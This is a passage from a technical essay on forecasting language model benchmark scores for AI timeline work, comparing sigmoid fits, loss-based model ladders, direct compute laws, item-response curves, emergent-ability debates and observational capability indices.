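The early scores determine only the product of the range and eᵃ. Cutting the range to 0.6 and raising a by ln(1/0.6) (0.51) leaves that product unchanged. With a slope of 2, that increase in a lowers the midpoint by 0.255 orders of magnitude, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵·⁷⁴⁵.

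This example is easier than most because the forecaster knows the slope and the floor. Usually both are unknown as well, and on a multiple-choice test a score of 27% could be the start of a rise or the result of lucky guessing. Training more small models reduces the noise but adds no information about the top of the curve, so it helps more to include a model near or past the midpoint.

People who extrapolate therefore have to assume a ceiling. Auditing the answer key can give an upper limit, since a model that answers every question correctly will score only about 95% if 5% of the key is wrong. But an audit can't show that current training methods will reach that limit. In Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, pass rates on the same problems levelled off at different values depending on the method.

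### Predicting through loss

The second route predicts loss from compute, then benchmark scores from loss. Loss falls steadily even while a model's score is still at chance, so much smaller models provide useful data. Lukas Finnveden used a version of this route in an early extrapolation for timeline work.

The clearest demonstration is *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), in which Bhagia, Liu and colleagues aimed to predict two language models' scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using about 1% of the compute needed to train the models. One model had 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and the other had 13 billion and 5 trillion.

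1. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models. There were four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each was trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The architecture and the mix of training data were the same as for the targets.
2. For each benchmark they measured the model's loss on the text of the correct answers, divided by length. This "task loss" is closer to the benchmark than loss on general text.
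3. They fitted task loss to the number of parameters N and tokens D with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, because both targets are heavily overtrained.
4. They fitted a sigmoid from task loss to score. For this they could use checkpoints saved during training as well as the finished models, which gave them about 1,400 points instead of 16.
5. They put each target's N and D into the first curve and the resulting loss into the second.

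The fourth step assumes something about the ceiling. The small models sometimes scored too low for the sigmoid fit to be stable, so Bhagia and colleagues added an artificial data point with a loss of zero and a score of 100%.

The table below gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter target. The middle columns show the size of the error in each step as a percentage of the true value. The second step's error is measured with the true loss as input.

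| Benchmark | Error in loss | Error in score, given the true loss | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 81.2% | 82.0% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 58.7% | 59.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 75.7% | 72.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 44.2% | 49.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 76.6% | 84.6% |
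| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 51.5% | 61.9% |

The method's predictions were off by an average of 3.8 points for this model and 4.2 for the larger one. They were off by less than a point for both models on MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, and by 8 to 11 points on the two ARC benchmarks, which use school science questions.

Errors in the two steps can add up or cancel. On both ARC benchmarks, the first curve predicted too high a loss and the second gave too low a score for any given loss, so the errors added up. On Social IQa, the predicted loss was also too high, but the second curve gave too high a score, and most of the error cancelled. A good final prediction is therefore weak evidence that both curves are right. Bhagia and colleagues attribute the second curve's low scores to the difficulty of extrapolating its slope from small models, which is much the same problem as the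 unknown ceiling.

The largest prediction error for either target was 0.70 logits, on ARC-Easy, far smaller than the 1.85 in the earlier invented example. But these researchers knew N and D exactly, controlled the data, and predicted the scores of plain pretrained models. They also dropped two benchmarks on which the ladder models did not improve steadily, and chose a question format that suits small models. In the more common format, where the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, models show no ability until they have several billion parameters.

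I would not use the variation in loss between checkpoints to set error bars or judge in advance which predictions to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured this variation over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model, and report a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the second step across ten benchmarks. Most of that correlation comes from Winogrande, one of the two benchmarks they had dropped, and without it the correlation is about 0.33.

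Averages over many benchmarks are easier to predict than single ones. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, related the average share of wrong answers on 17 tasks to the loss L on general web text:

average error = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are constants that they fitted to small models trained on the same data. The formula predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 1 percentage point, using experiments that took a twentieth of its compute. They found individual tasks harder to predict. They had limited the 17 tasks to those on which at least one 154-million-parameter model scored at least 10 percentage points above chance, which excluded tasks where improvement starts only in larger models.

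Average scores are easier to predict partly because individual errors cancel out. In the table above, the average miss is 3.8 points, but the predicted average score is only 2.7 points below the actual one, because two of the eight errors go in the opposite direction from the other six.

### One curve or two

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the stepping stone does more harm than good. In a December 2025 paper from Apple, they trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter in the main series, and fitted a direct law with only two constants per benchmark:

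−ln Q = m / C^α

Q is the score after rescaling, so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. The direct law is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of compute, but unlike the sigmoid it is lopsided. Suppose α is 0.2 and Q is 50% at some level of compute. Ten times the compute then gives 65%, and 10,000 times gives 90%. A sigmoid through the first two of those points gives 92% for the last, which is close. With a ten-thousandth of the compute, the direct law gives 1% and the sigmoid 8%, so the choice of formula matters most when scores are close to guessing.

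They fitted the law to models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The error averaged 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks and ranged from 0.5 on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more complex formula with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points, though each formula did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

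In a separate comparison, the direct law's predictions were off by 1.5 points on average, while those of the two-step methods were off by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in predicted loss, which are amplified by the second curve, the one that maps loss to score.

Bhagia and colleagues had also tried a one-step version and reached the opposite conclusion. Theirs did worse than two steps on four of eight benchmarks, and on one of those, CommonsenseQA, the fit failed. Differences between the studies may explain the disagreement. The ladder study's one-step formula had seven free constants fitted to only 16 finished models, while the Apple law has two constants and was fitted to many more models. The ladder study also extrapolated further, to targets that took about 80 and 200 times as much compute as its largest small model, compared with at most 6.7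 times in the Apple study.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4x to 5x a year, so a 6.7x increase is a little over a year of progress. The direct law looks better over that range when there are plenty of training runs to fit. Nobody has shown that it stays better over the two or more orders of magnitude of compute that separate timeline hypotheses. It also has a built-in ceiling of 100%, although Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling.

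Their claim comes with several conditions, which they state plainly.

Predicting scores from compute requires the training data to stay the same. The main series of models was trained on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics. For a second series, trained only on a collection of web pages called C4, the law still fitted eight general benchmarks, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance. Two models with equal compute can therefore score very differently on the same benchmark, and no curve based on compute alone can describe both.

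The fits are also unreliable below a threshold that differs by benchmark, so runs that scored less than 5 points above chance were excluded. A forecaster can't know the threshold for a new benchmark until some model has passed it, and scores on some benchmarks improve too abruptly for a smooth curve to be much use.

Finally, the law describes only pretrained models, but developers publish scores for post-trained ones. Zhang and colleagues found that this matters little on MMLU-Pro, where pretrained models are already close to the 98th-percentile curve, but a lot on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where they are well below it. A curve from pretrained models would therefore predict mathematics scores that are much too low for post-trained models.

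The Apple study does extend the law in two useful directions. With separate terms for parameters and tokens, it covers overtrained models, and it missed by 1.8 points on the largest and most overtrained runs. It can also include extra attempts at the time of use. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts worked and fitted

ln(−ln Q) = ln m + α ln C + β ln k + δ ln C ln k

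In this version the fitted α and β are negative, because −ln Q falls as the score rises. The last term lets extra attempts help a better-trained model more, as they did in practice. The predictions missed by an average of 2.8 points on larger models and larger k. A forecaster can use the fit to estimate how much training compute extra attempts can replace, but only for problems where an automatic check can identify a successful attempt.

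### Loss across different developers

A two-step forecast also depends on the second curve, from loss to score, holding for models from other developers. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested that curve alone by giving it the true loss, which removed any error from the first step. On 66 tasks, the fitted sigmoids were still off by 3.6 points on average. The error was about four times as large on model families outside the fitted data as on new runs of familiar models. Those outside families had different training text, and one had a different architecture.

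Their alternative is a small neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its loss on each token. Its predictions missed by 2.0 points, and its 80% prediction ranges contained 78% of the actual scores, which is unusually good. But it needs data from the first fifth of the training run, which a developer has and an outsider trying to predict the scores of next year's models does not.

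Loss is a still worse predictor of benchmark performance for reasoning models. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this ranking with the models' order on six hard benchmarks, including competition mathematics and programming. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

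A better measure was how well each model predicted the tokens of worked solutions written by stronger models. A weighted combination of such statistics reached 0.81 on benchmarks that Patel and colleagues had held out. A model's token predictions thus contain benchmark-relevant information, but averaging the loss over generic text discards most of it. Post-training probably also contributes to the failure.

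Companies rarely publish any of these losses for their closed models, so outsiders generally cannot use loss to predict scores, even where that method works. They can instead fit scores directly to compute, or replace loss with a public metric, as Pimpale and colleagues did with a capability measure built from benchmark scores.

### One curve for each question

All of these methods treat a benchmark as a single thing with a single curve. A benchmark is really a collection of questions, some much harder than others, and Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, give each question its own curve. They borrow the approach from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring human exams. A model has an ability θ that rises in a straight line with log compute, and question j has a difficulty zⱼ and a discrimination dⱼ, which is how sharply it separates strong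 models from weak ones:

θ = a × log C + b

expected score = average over all questions of sigmoid(dⱼ × (θ − zⱼ))

A benchmark's overall score need not follow a sigmoid. For example, a benchmark might have a floor of zero, with half its questions having their midpoint at 10²⁴ FLOP, the other half at 10²⁷, and every question's curve having a slope of 2. The overall score would then be 25% at 10²⁴, 45% at 10²⁵, 50% at 10²⁵·⁵ and 55% at 10²⁶. A forecaster who fitted a single sigmoid to the models up to 10²⁵·⁵ would conclude that the benchmark had a ceiling of about 50%. But the score would rise to 75% at 10²⁷ and 94% at 10²⁸, as someone who knew the difficulty of the second half would have expected.

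Truong and colleagues tested the method on 6,612 checkpoints of small models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 data mixtures. They estimated the difficulties from five of the mixtures. For the other 20, they asked each model only 50 questions per benchmark, extrapolated from the smaller models to the billion-parameter size, and checked how often they correctly predicted which of two mixtures would produce the higher-scoring model.

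This version uses the probability that a model gives to the correct option, which changes more smoothly than a right-or-wrong score. It matched the best conventional method on MMLU and the two ARC benchmarks and beat it on four others. It found no usable trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Nearly all the questions in those benchmarks are similarly difficult, so a model's answers to a few of them add little information about its ability.

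They also estimated ability from easy questions alone and used it to predict scores on hard ones. For instance, predictions based on ability measured on ARC-Easy closely matched the score curve on ARC-Challenge. This is the most promising result for timeline tests, because those tests depend on the hard questions.

But most of the pretraining evidence is about rankings. If the method predicted every mixture's score 10 points too low, it would still rank the mixtures perfectly, but a likelihood ratio based on those predictions could be badly wrong. The models are also tiny by current standards. Training a billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/2,500 of GPT-3's compute.

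The method also requires each question's difficulty in advance, which is estimated from earlier models' answers. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to established benchmarks. If no model has yet made progress on the hardest third of a new benchmark's questions, those questions could have any difficulty above the best model's current ability, and the top third of the score curve is as uncertain as it was with a single sigmoid.

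## Abrupt and irregular improvements in benchmark scores

Sigmoid and two-step fits work best where scores improve steadily. On some tasks, increasingly large models score no better than guessing until one suddenly does well. A forecaster who has seen only the flat part of such a curve cannot tell whether or when scores will rise.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models do not, and they collected dozens of examples. On two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero until it reached 10²³. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than chance, while models trained with between 3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better.

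These models are far apart in training compute. GPT-3's two largest versions differ by a factor of 13, which is more than a year and a half of growth at 5x a year. A score that rose steeply but smoothly between them would look the same as a sudden jump.

Scores that stay flat as training compute grows can still improve with more compute, as one of the examples shows. Word in Context tests whether a model understands a word's meaning in a sentence. Neither GPT-3 nor DeepMind's Chinchilla beat chance on it when given a single example, even at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM, which had broadly the same design, later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

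### How scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that most of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer counts only if all of its n tokens are right, and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

exact-match score = pⁿ

| Token accuracy | Loss per token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
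|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 33% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 77% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 95% | 82% |

For 20-token answers, raising token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 11 percentage points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. Early progress doesn't show up on a small test. At a token accuracy of 0.70, the score is 0.08%, so a model would most likely get nothing right on 100 questions and about 8 right on 10,000.

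Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether scoring rules can make improvements look abrupt, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. When they still required every digit to be correct but added many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks use those rules.

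The formula explains a long stretch near zero better than it explains a leap. Since p = e^(−loss), it is equivalent to

−ln(score) = n × loss per token

If the loss per token is a power law in compute, this relationship is the law that Krajewski and colleagues fitted directly to benchmark scores, and longer answers give a larger constant m. Scores on longer answers therefore rise at higher compute, but no more steeply on a logarithmic scale. For the score to rise from 10% to 90%, the loss has to fall by a factor of 22, whatever the length of the answer. If the loss halves with each tenfold increase in compute, that takes 4.4 orders of magnitude. A rise from 10% to 90% within one order of magnitude would require something else, such as an unusually fast fall in the loss.

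Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they saw the loss on the correct answers improve while scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise. They also noted that strict scoring of final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps of a calculation become better than chance. Many of their examples were also classification tasks, which do not require a model to get a long answer entirely right.

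The formula's independence assumption is also false, as Schaeffer and his co-authors acknowledge. A model with a token accuracy of 0.90 scores 12% if its errors are independent, but 90% if they all fall in the same tenth of the answers.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

On a multiple-choice test, a model can assign more probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong, because a wrong option has gained even more. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how much this matters by measuring how closely models' results on each question followed their training compute, using five families of open models. Their findings for ARC-Challenge, the harder of the two sets of school science questions, are below.

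1. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer's text, out of everything the model could have written. On about 90% of questions, its correlation with compute was above 0.75.
2. Exponentiating turns this into a probability. The order of the models stays the same, so the rank correlation does too.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share. Only 40% of questions now had a correlation above 0.75.
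4. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share. This weakened the relation with compute further.

An invented question shows how the third and fourth steps do this. Each probability is for the text of one option, and the two remaining wrong options stay at 1% each.

| Model | Correct option | Most tempting wrong option | Correct option's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
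| Small | 2% | 3% | 29% | Wrong |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | 33% | Wrong |
| Large | 6% | 5% | 46% | Right |

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the probability a model gives the correct option rises steadily with training compute, but its score depends just as much on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Two models with the same loss on the correct answers can therefore get different scores. This is a weakness in methods that predict scores from that loss alone, such as the one used in the model-ladder study by Bhagia and colleagues.

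A smoother scoring rule can remove jumps and still leave scores difficult to predict. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to the options, so it changes gradually where accuracy switches between right and wrong. In the 2023 paper, LaMDA's apparent jumps disappeared under the Brier score. In the 2024 paper, the Brier score followed compute about as poorly as the correct option's share of the probability did, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options.

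These correlations are for single questions, and some of the noise will cancel out over a whole benchmark. The fourth step in particular looks worse than it is, because each question is scored only as right or wrong. The effect of the wrong options need not cancel, though, because larger models may assign high probability to the same kinds of wrong answer on many questions. Schaeffer et al. (2024) suggest modelling the probabilities of the wrong options too. They found some regularity in how these probabilities change with compute, but they present a scaling law for wrong answers only as a possibility.

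### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Changing the scoring rule does not remove every abrupt improvement. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and compared each model's pretraining loss with its scores on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, and a Chinese counterpart of each), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores climbed gradually.

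Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, by the probability of the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat at first and began to improve at the same loss as before. This is good evidence that right-or-wrong scoring does not create the threshold on those two benchmarks. They did not rescore the two mathematics benchmarks, where a model must produce the exact final answer, so Schaeffer's explanation could still apply there.

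Their 28 smaller models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four difficult benchmarks. A forecaster with only those models would have had useful trends for the other eight benchmarks but no improvement to extrapolate from on these four.

The threshold at which MMLU scores jump may depend more on the test's format than on knowledge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that the jump occurs when a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions. This matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, because the scores developers publish depend on handling the format as well as on knowledge.

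Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the abruptness to luck. Researchers usually train one model of each size, with one random seed, which sets the model's initial values and the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the most common score jumped sharply, but the share of successful runs rose much more gradually.

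There was still one real threshold, a minimum size (three layers, in one series) below which no model could learn the task. Some runs suddenly succeeded at that size, but most did not succeed until the models were larger, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have overestimated the threshold.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the model's loss on its worst token. They also appeared on MMLU, where the researchers avoided training large models from scratch 80 times by resetting the top of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, with 80 different seeds and continuing its training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions.

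- With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, most runs scored near zero because they failed to give a valid answer.
- With 10%, one group stayed near zero and the other reached 25% (chance) or more.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored at about chance or better in every run with the 10% mixture. The models in this experiment are tiny by current standards, and resetting part of a trained model only roughly approximates training a new one, so the experiment does not show how much luck affects the largest models.

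If luck does matter at that scale, an average is a poor prediction. Suppose 30% of runs reach 80% on a benchmark and the rest score zero. The average score is 24%, but no run scores near that. The forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that a run succeeds and the score if it does. A forecast that assumes bell-shaped errors around a single curve would assign most of the probability to scores that never occur.

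Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026) looked inside models for a cause of abrupt improvements. They studied Pythia, a series of open models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and checkpoints saved throughout training. One task was to continue a repeated string of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the rest of the smaller models learned it abruptly at different points in training. All the models with 160 million parameters or more learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

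The jumps coincided with changes in the models' attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model uses. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after a jump into the checkpoint from just before it. This produced most of the improvement, so the main obstacle was learning which earlier tokens to use.

A benchmark score can rise smoothly even if a model learns each skill abruptly. If the questions need many different skills, and the model learns them at different times, the jumps average out. If most of the questions depend on the same skill, such as answering in the right format, the score jumps when the model learns it.

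### How often scores follow a simple trend

Researchers often cite a figure of 39% for how often downstream scaling laws hold. It comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, and it is narrower than it sounds. They took the 46 tasks in the data of Gadre and colleagues, whose formula for average error appeared earlier, and plotted models' scores on each task against their loss on general text. On 18 of the 46, or 39%, scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

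- inverse, where scores fall as the loss improves
- nonmonotonic, where scores change direction
- noisy
- trendless
- breakthrough, where scores stay flat and then rise, roughly as a sigmoid does

The 39% is therefore the share of tasks with a near-linear relation to loss in one collection of fairly small models, not a measure of how often compute predicts a score. Breakthrough tasks count as irregular because their scores are hard to extrapolate, although a forecaster who already has models past the midpoint could fit a sigmoid to them. Lourie, Hu and Cho give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher might get a somewhat different count from the same plots.

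Their comparison of two research groups' results is more worrying for forecasters. The groups tested ten of the same tasks and used some of the same training text, but differed in details such as model design, prompts and the number of answer options. On CommonsenseQA, the scores changed direction in one group's data and followed a clean trend in the other's. BoolQ showed no trend in one set only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. One software package had the wrong answer key for Social IQa, so the researchers left that benchmark out of their analysis.

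Krajewski and colleagues' accurate predictions from compute do not contradict this, because the researchers kept the training data fixed and left out the runs closest to chance, where irregular cases make prediction hardest.

Some of the irregularity probably comes from how researchers train and sample their models, and better experiments could remove it. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average scores fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, while the average of the successful runs kept rising. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that models with 4 million to 34 million parameters are also very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They could not see a scaling law even for loss when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, but with 256 the law was clear and accurate. They still conclude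 that choosing metrics carefully reduces irregularity on benchmarks but does not eliminate it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Loss and capability with the same training data

Du and colleagues also found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss got about the same scores on all 12 benchmarks, whether developers had reached that loss with more parameters or more tokens. A threshold in loss therefore corresponds to many combinations of size and data, which is one reason the compute at which an ability appears can vary between model families.

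Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested how far this extends, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one part of the training setup at a time and compared a model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The two losses followed

L_test − E_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ

where each E is the lowest loss that the model could reach on that data with unlimited training, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the model's size, context length or optimiser settings barely moved the curve. Neither did switching between Llama and Mamba, two very different designs, and changing the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually had only a small effect. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Even removing duplicates from the same collection of text shifted it slightly.

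This makes loss a good measure of capability within one developer's series of models, as long as the training data stay the same. It is much less useful for comparing models from different companies, which train on different and mostly secret data. Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 does not apply to another company's model, and even within one company, the relation between loss and capability may no longer hold after the data mixture changes.

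The loss in this equation also differs from a published score. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers, which ignores the wrong options. Their formula fitted a Mamba model's loss on ARC-Challenge well even though the model never scored above chance. In Zhao and colleagues' MMLU experiment, the 80 runs formed one smooth cluster by pretraining loss but two by MMLU results. Near a threshold, a model's loss may therefore not be enough to tell which group it belongs to.

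### Getting back to the published score

If Schaeffer et al. (2023) are right about a benchmark, a forecaster can detect early progress by using a smoother metric. But tests of timeline models use published scores, so the smoother metric helps only if the forecaster can convert its predicted value into a score on the published metric.

Converting a smooth metric into a benchmark score can fail even when the metric is predicted perfectly. Krajewski and colleagues report that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with 1,000 times less compute. OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate across problems, which behaves more smoothly than the average pass rate. On a test of two problems, a model that solves each one 30% of the time has an average log pass rate of −1.20 and a score of 30%. A model that solves one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the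 time has the same average log pass rate but a score of 50%. The forecaster therefore also has to predict how pass rates vary between problems to recover the score.

To predict scores on exact-match benchmarks from token accuracy, a forecaster also needs to know how errors cluster within answers. The forecaster can estimate this from older models that have both token-level results and published scores, and check whether the clustering stays stable as models improve. Even then, a small error in predicted token accuracy becomes a larger error in the predicted score. If an answer has 20 independent tokens and the predicted token accuracy is 0.95, give or take 0.01, the score could be anywhere from 29% to 44%. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecaster needs the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, and outsiders usually cannot get these for closed models.

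If Du and colleagues are right about a benchmark, a forecaster can't predict when the rise will begin by using a smoother version of the score. The forecaster needs results from at least one comparable model past the threshold, or has to spread the prediction over a range of possible starting points. That range has to include the near future. Word in Context scores were still at chance at 5 × 10²³ FLOP but above chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴. At the recent growth rate of the largest training runs, that fivefold increase in compute takes about a year.

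## Capability scales estimated from many benchmarks

Even when a developer keeps a model's training compute and loss secret, its benchmark results are usually public. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, so a forecaster can combine many results into a general measure of capability and use it to predict a model's score on another test.

### Observational scaling laws

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted scaling relations to models that other people had already trained. They called these observational scaling laws to distinguish them from laws fitted to a controlled series of training runs.

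Ruan and his co-authors collected scores for 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks, covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and several languages. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that share a training method, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures most of the remaining differences, and so on. If every model scored exactly ten points lower on one benchmark than on another, a single number per model would be enough to reproduce both columns.

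The real scores came fairly close to this. The first component, roughly a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. The second component mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third mostly programming.

The full method has three steps:

1. Use a model's benchmark scores to calculate its capability S, which consists of its values on the three components.
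2. Within each family f, relate capability to training compute C with a straight line, S = θ_f × log C + ν_f. The slope θ_f is the family's gain from extra compute, and ν_f sets its starting level.
3. Predict the score on the target benchmark as sigmoid(β·S + α), with the same β and α for every family.

For the second step, the lines for the first component had an R² above 0.9, meaning that compute accounted for over 90% of the variation within a family. Many families have only three to five models, so a high R² in any one of them is limited evidence. Three random scores would give a rising line with an R² above 0.9 about one time in ten. The evidence is stronger across families because the same pattern appeared repeatedly, including in families trained mainly on code or on many languages.

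The third step does not use compute, so it also works for closed models. To make the results easier to read, Ruan and colleagues converted each model's capability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This is a form of effective compute that uses Llama 2's algorithms as the reference. Like the index-based version, it is calculated from the model's scores, not its actual training compute.

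### Tests on emergent tasks and agents

A capability measure that predicts when a flat score will start to rise would solve part of the problem that emergent tasks pose for forecasters. Ruan and colleagues tested this on three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the two language tasks, they fitted curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² FLOP) and predicted the scores of the other 30. On the arithmetic tasks, too many of the 47 models were already near perfect, so they cut the compute limit to a quarter of Llama 2 7B's and removed the GSM8K mathematics benchmark from the capability measure.

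The capability measure predicted the larger models' scores much more accurately than training compute did. With dozens of models instead of five, the rise in scores also appeared less abrupt, following a steep but smooth sigmoid. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024. By September they had checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions for the four tasks remained accurate.

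These tests required some of the weaker models to score slightly above chance, so the method doesn't help with a benchmark where every model still scores at chance.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to take a series of actions. They held out the top 10% of models on each and accurately predicted their scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. But the held-out models were only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. Three accurate predictions are encouraging but too few to estimate the typical error. Programming ability had a large weight in both fits, which suggests that a capability measure without a programming test would have predicted these scores less accurately.

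Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves to the GSM8K scores of models that answered directly and models that first wrote out their reasoning. Both curves extrapolated well, and the gap between them widened as capability rose. A forecaster comparing scores from different harnesses therefore can't correct for the difference by adding the same number of points to every model's score.

The method also requires testing only a few models on a new benchmark. Ruan and colleagues got nearly the same curves with 12 well-chosen models as with all 47.

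### The efficiency of the next family

The second step is a problem for timeline work because it depends on θ_f and ν_f, which Ruan and colleagues say are unknown in advance and estimate from existing models. Before a developer releases a new family, the fitted efficiencies of older families show only what other training methods achieved. Once the family is released, its benchmark scores show how capable it is, and the forecaster no longer needs a prediction from compute.

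Suppose a forecaster uses the most recent family's line and expects a future model to score 50% on a benchmark whose logit rises by 0.8 per order of magnitude of compute. The score will be 64% if the new model's family needs one-fifth as much compute for the same capability, and 36% if it needs five times as much.

The slope θ_f can also change, as it did between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 on Ho and colleagues' scale. The resulting prediction error grows with the length of the extrapolation.

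A reasonable response is to treat the next model family's efficiency as a draw from a distribution centred on the trend in algorithmic progress, with a width based on how much past families differed from that trend. Ruan and colleagues predicted larger models' scores well, but their results don't test such a distribution because the predictions used those models' own scores on other benchmarks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

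Epoch AI maintains the best-known scale of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses the approach of Ho and colleagues with different units. Each model m has one capability number, each benchmark b has a difficulty and a slope, and

score(m, b) = sigmoid(slope_b × (capability_m − difficulty_b))

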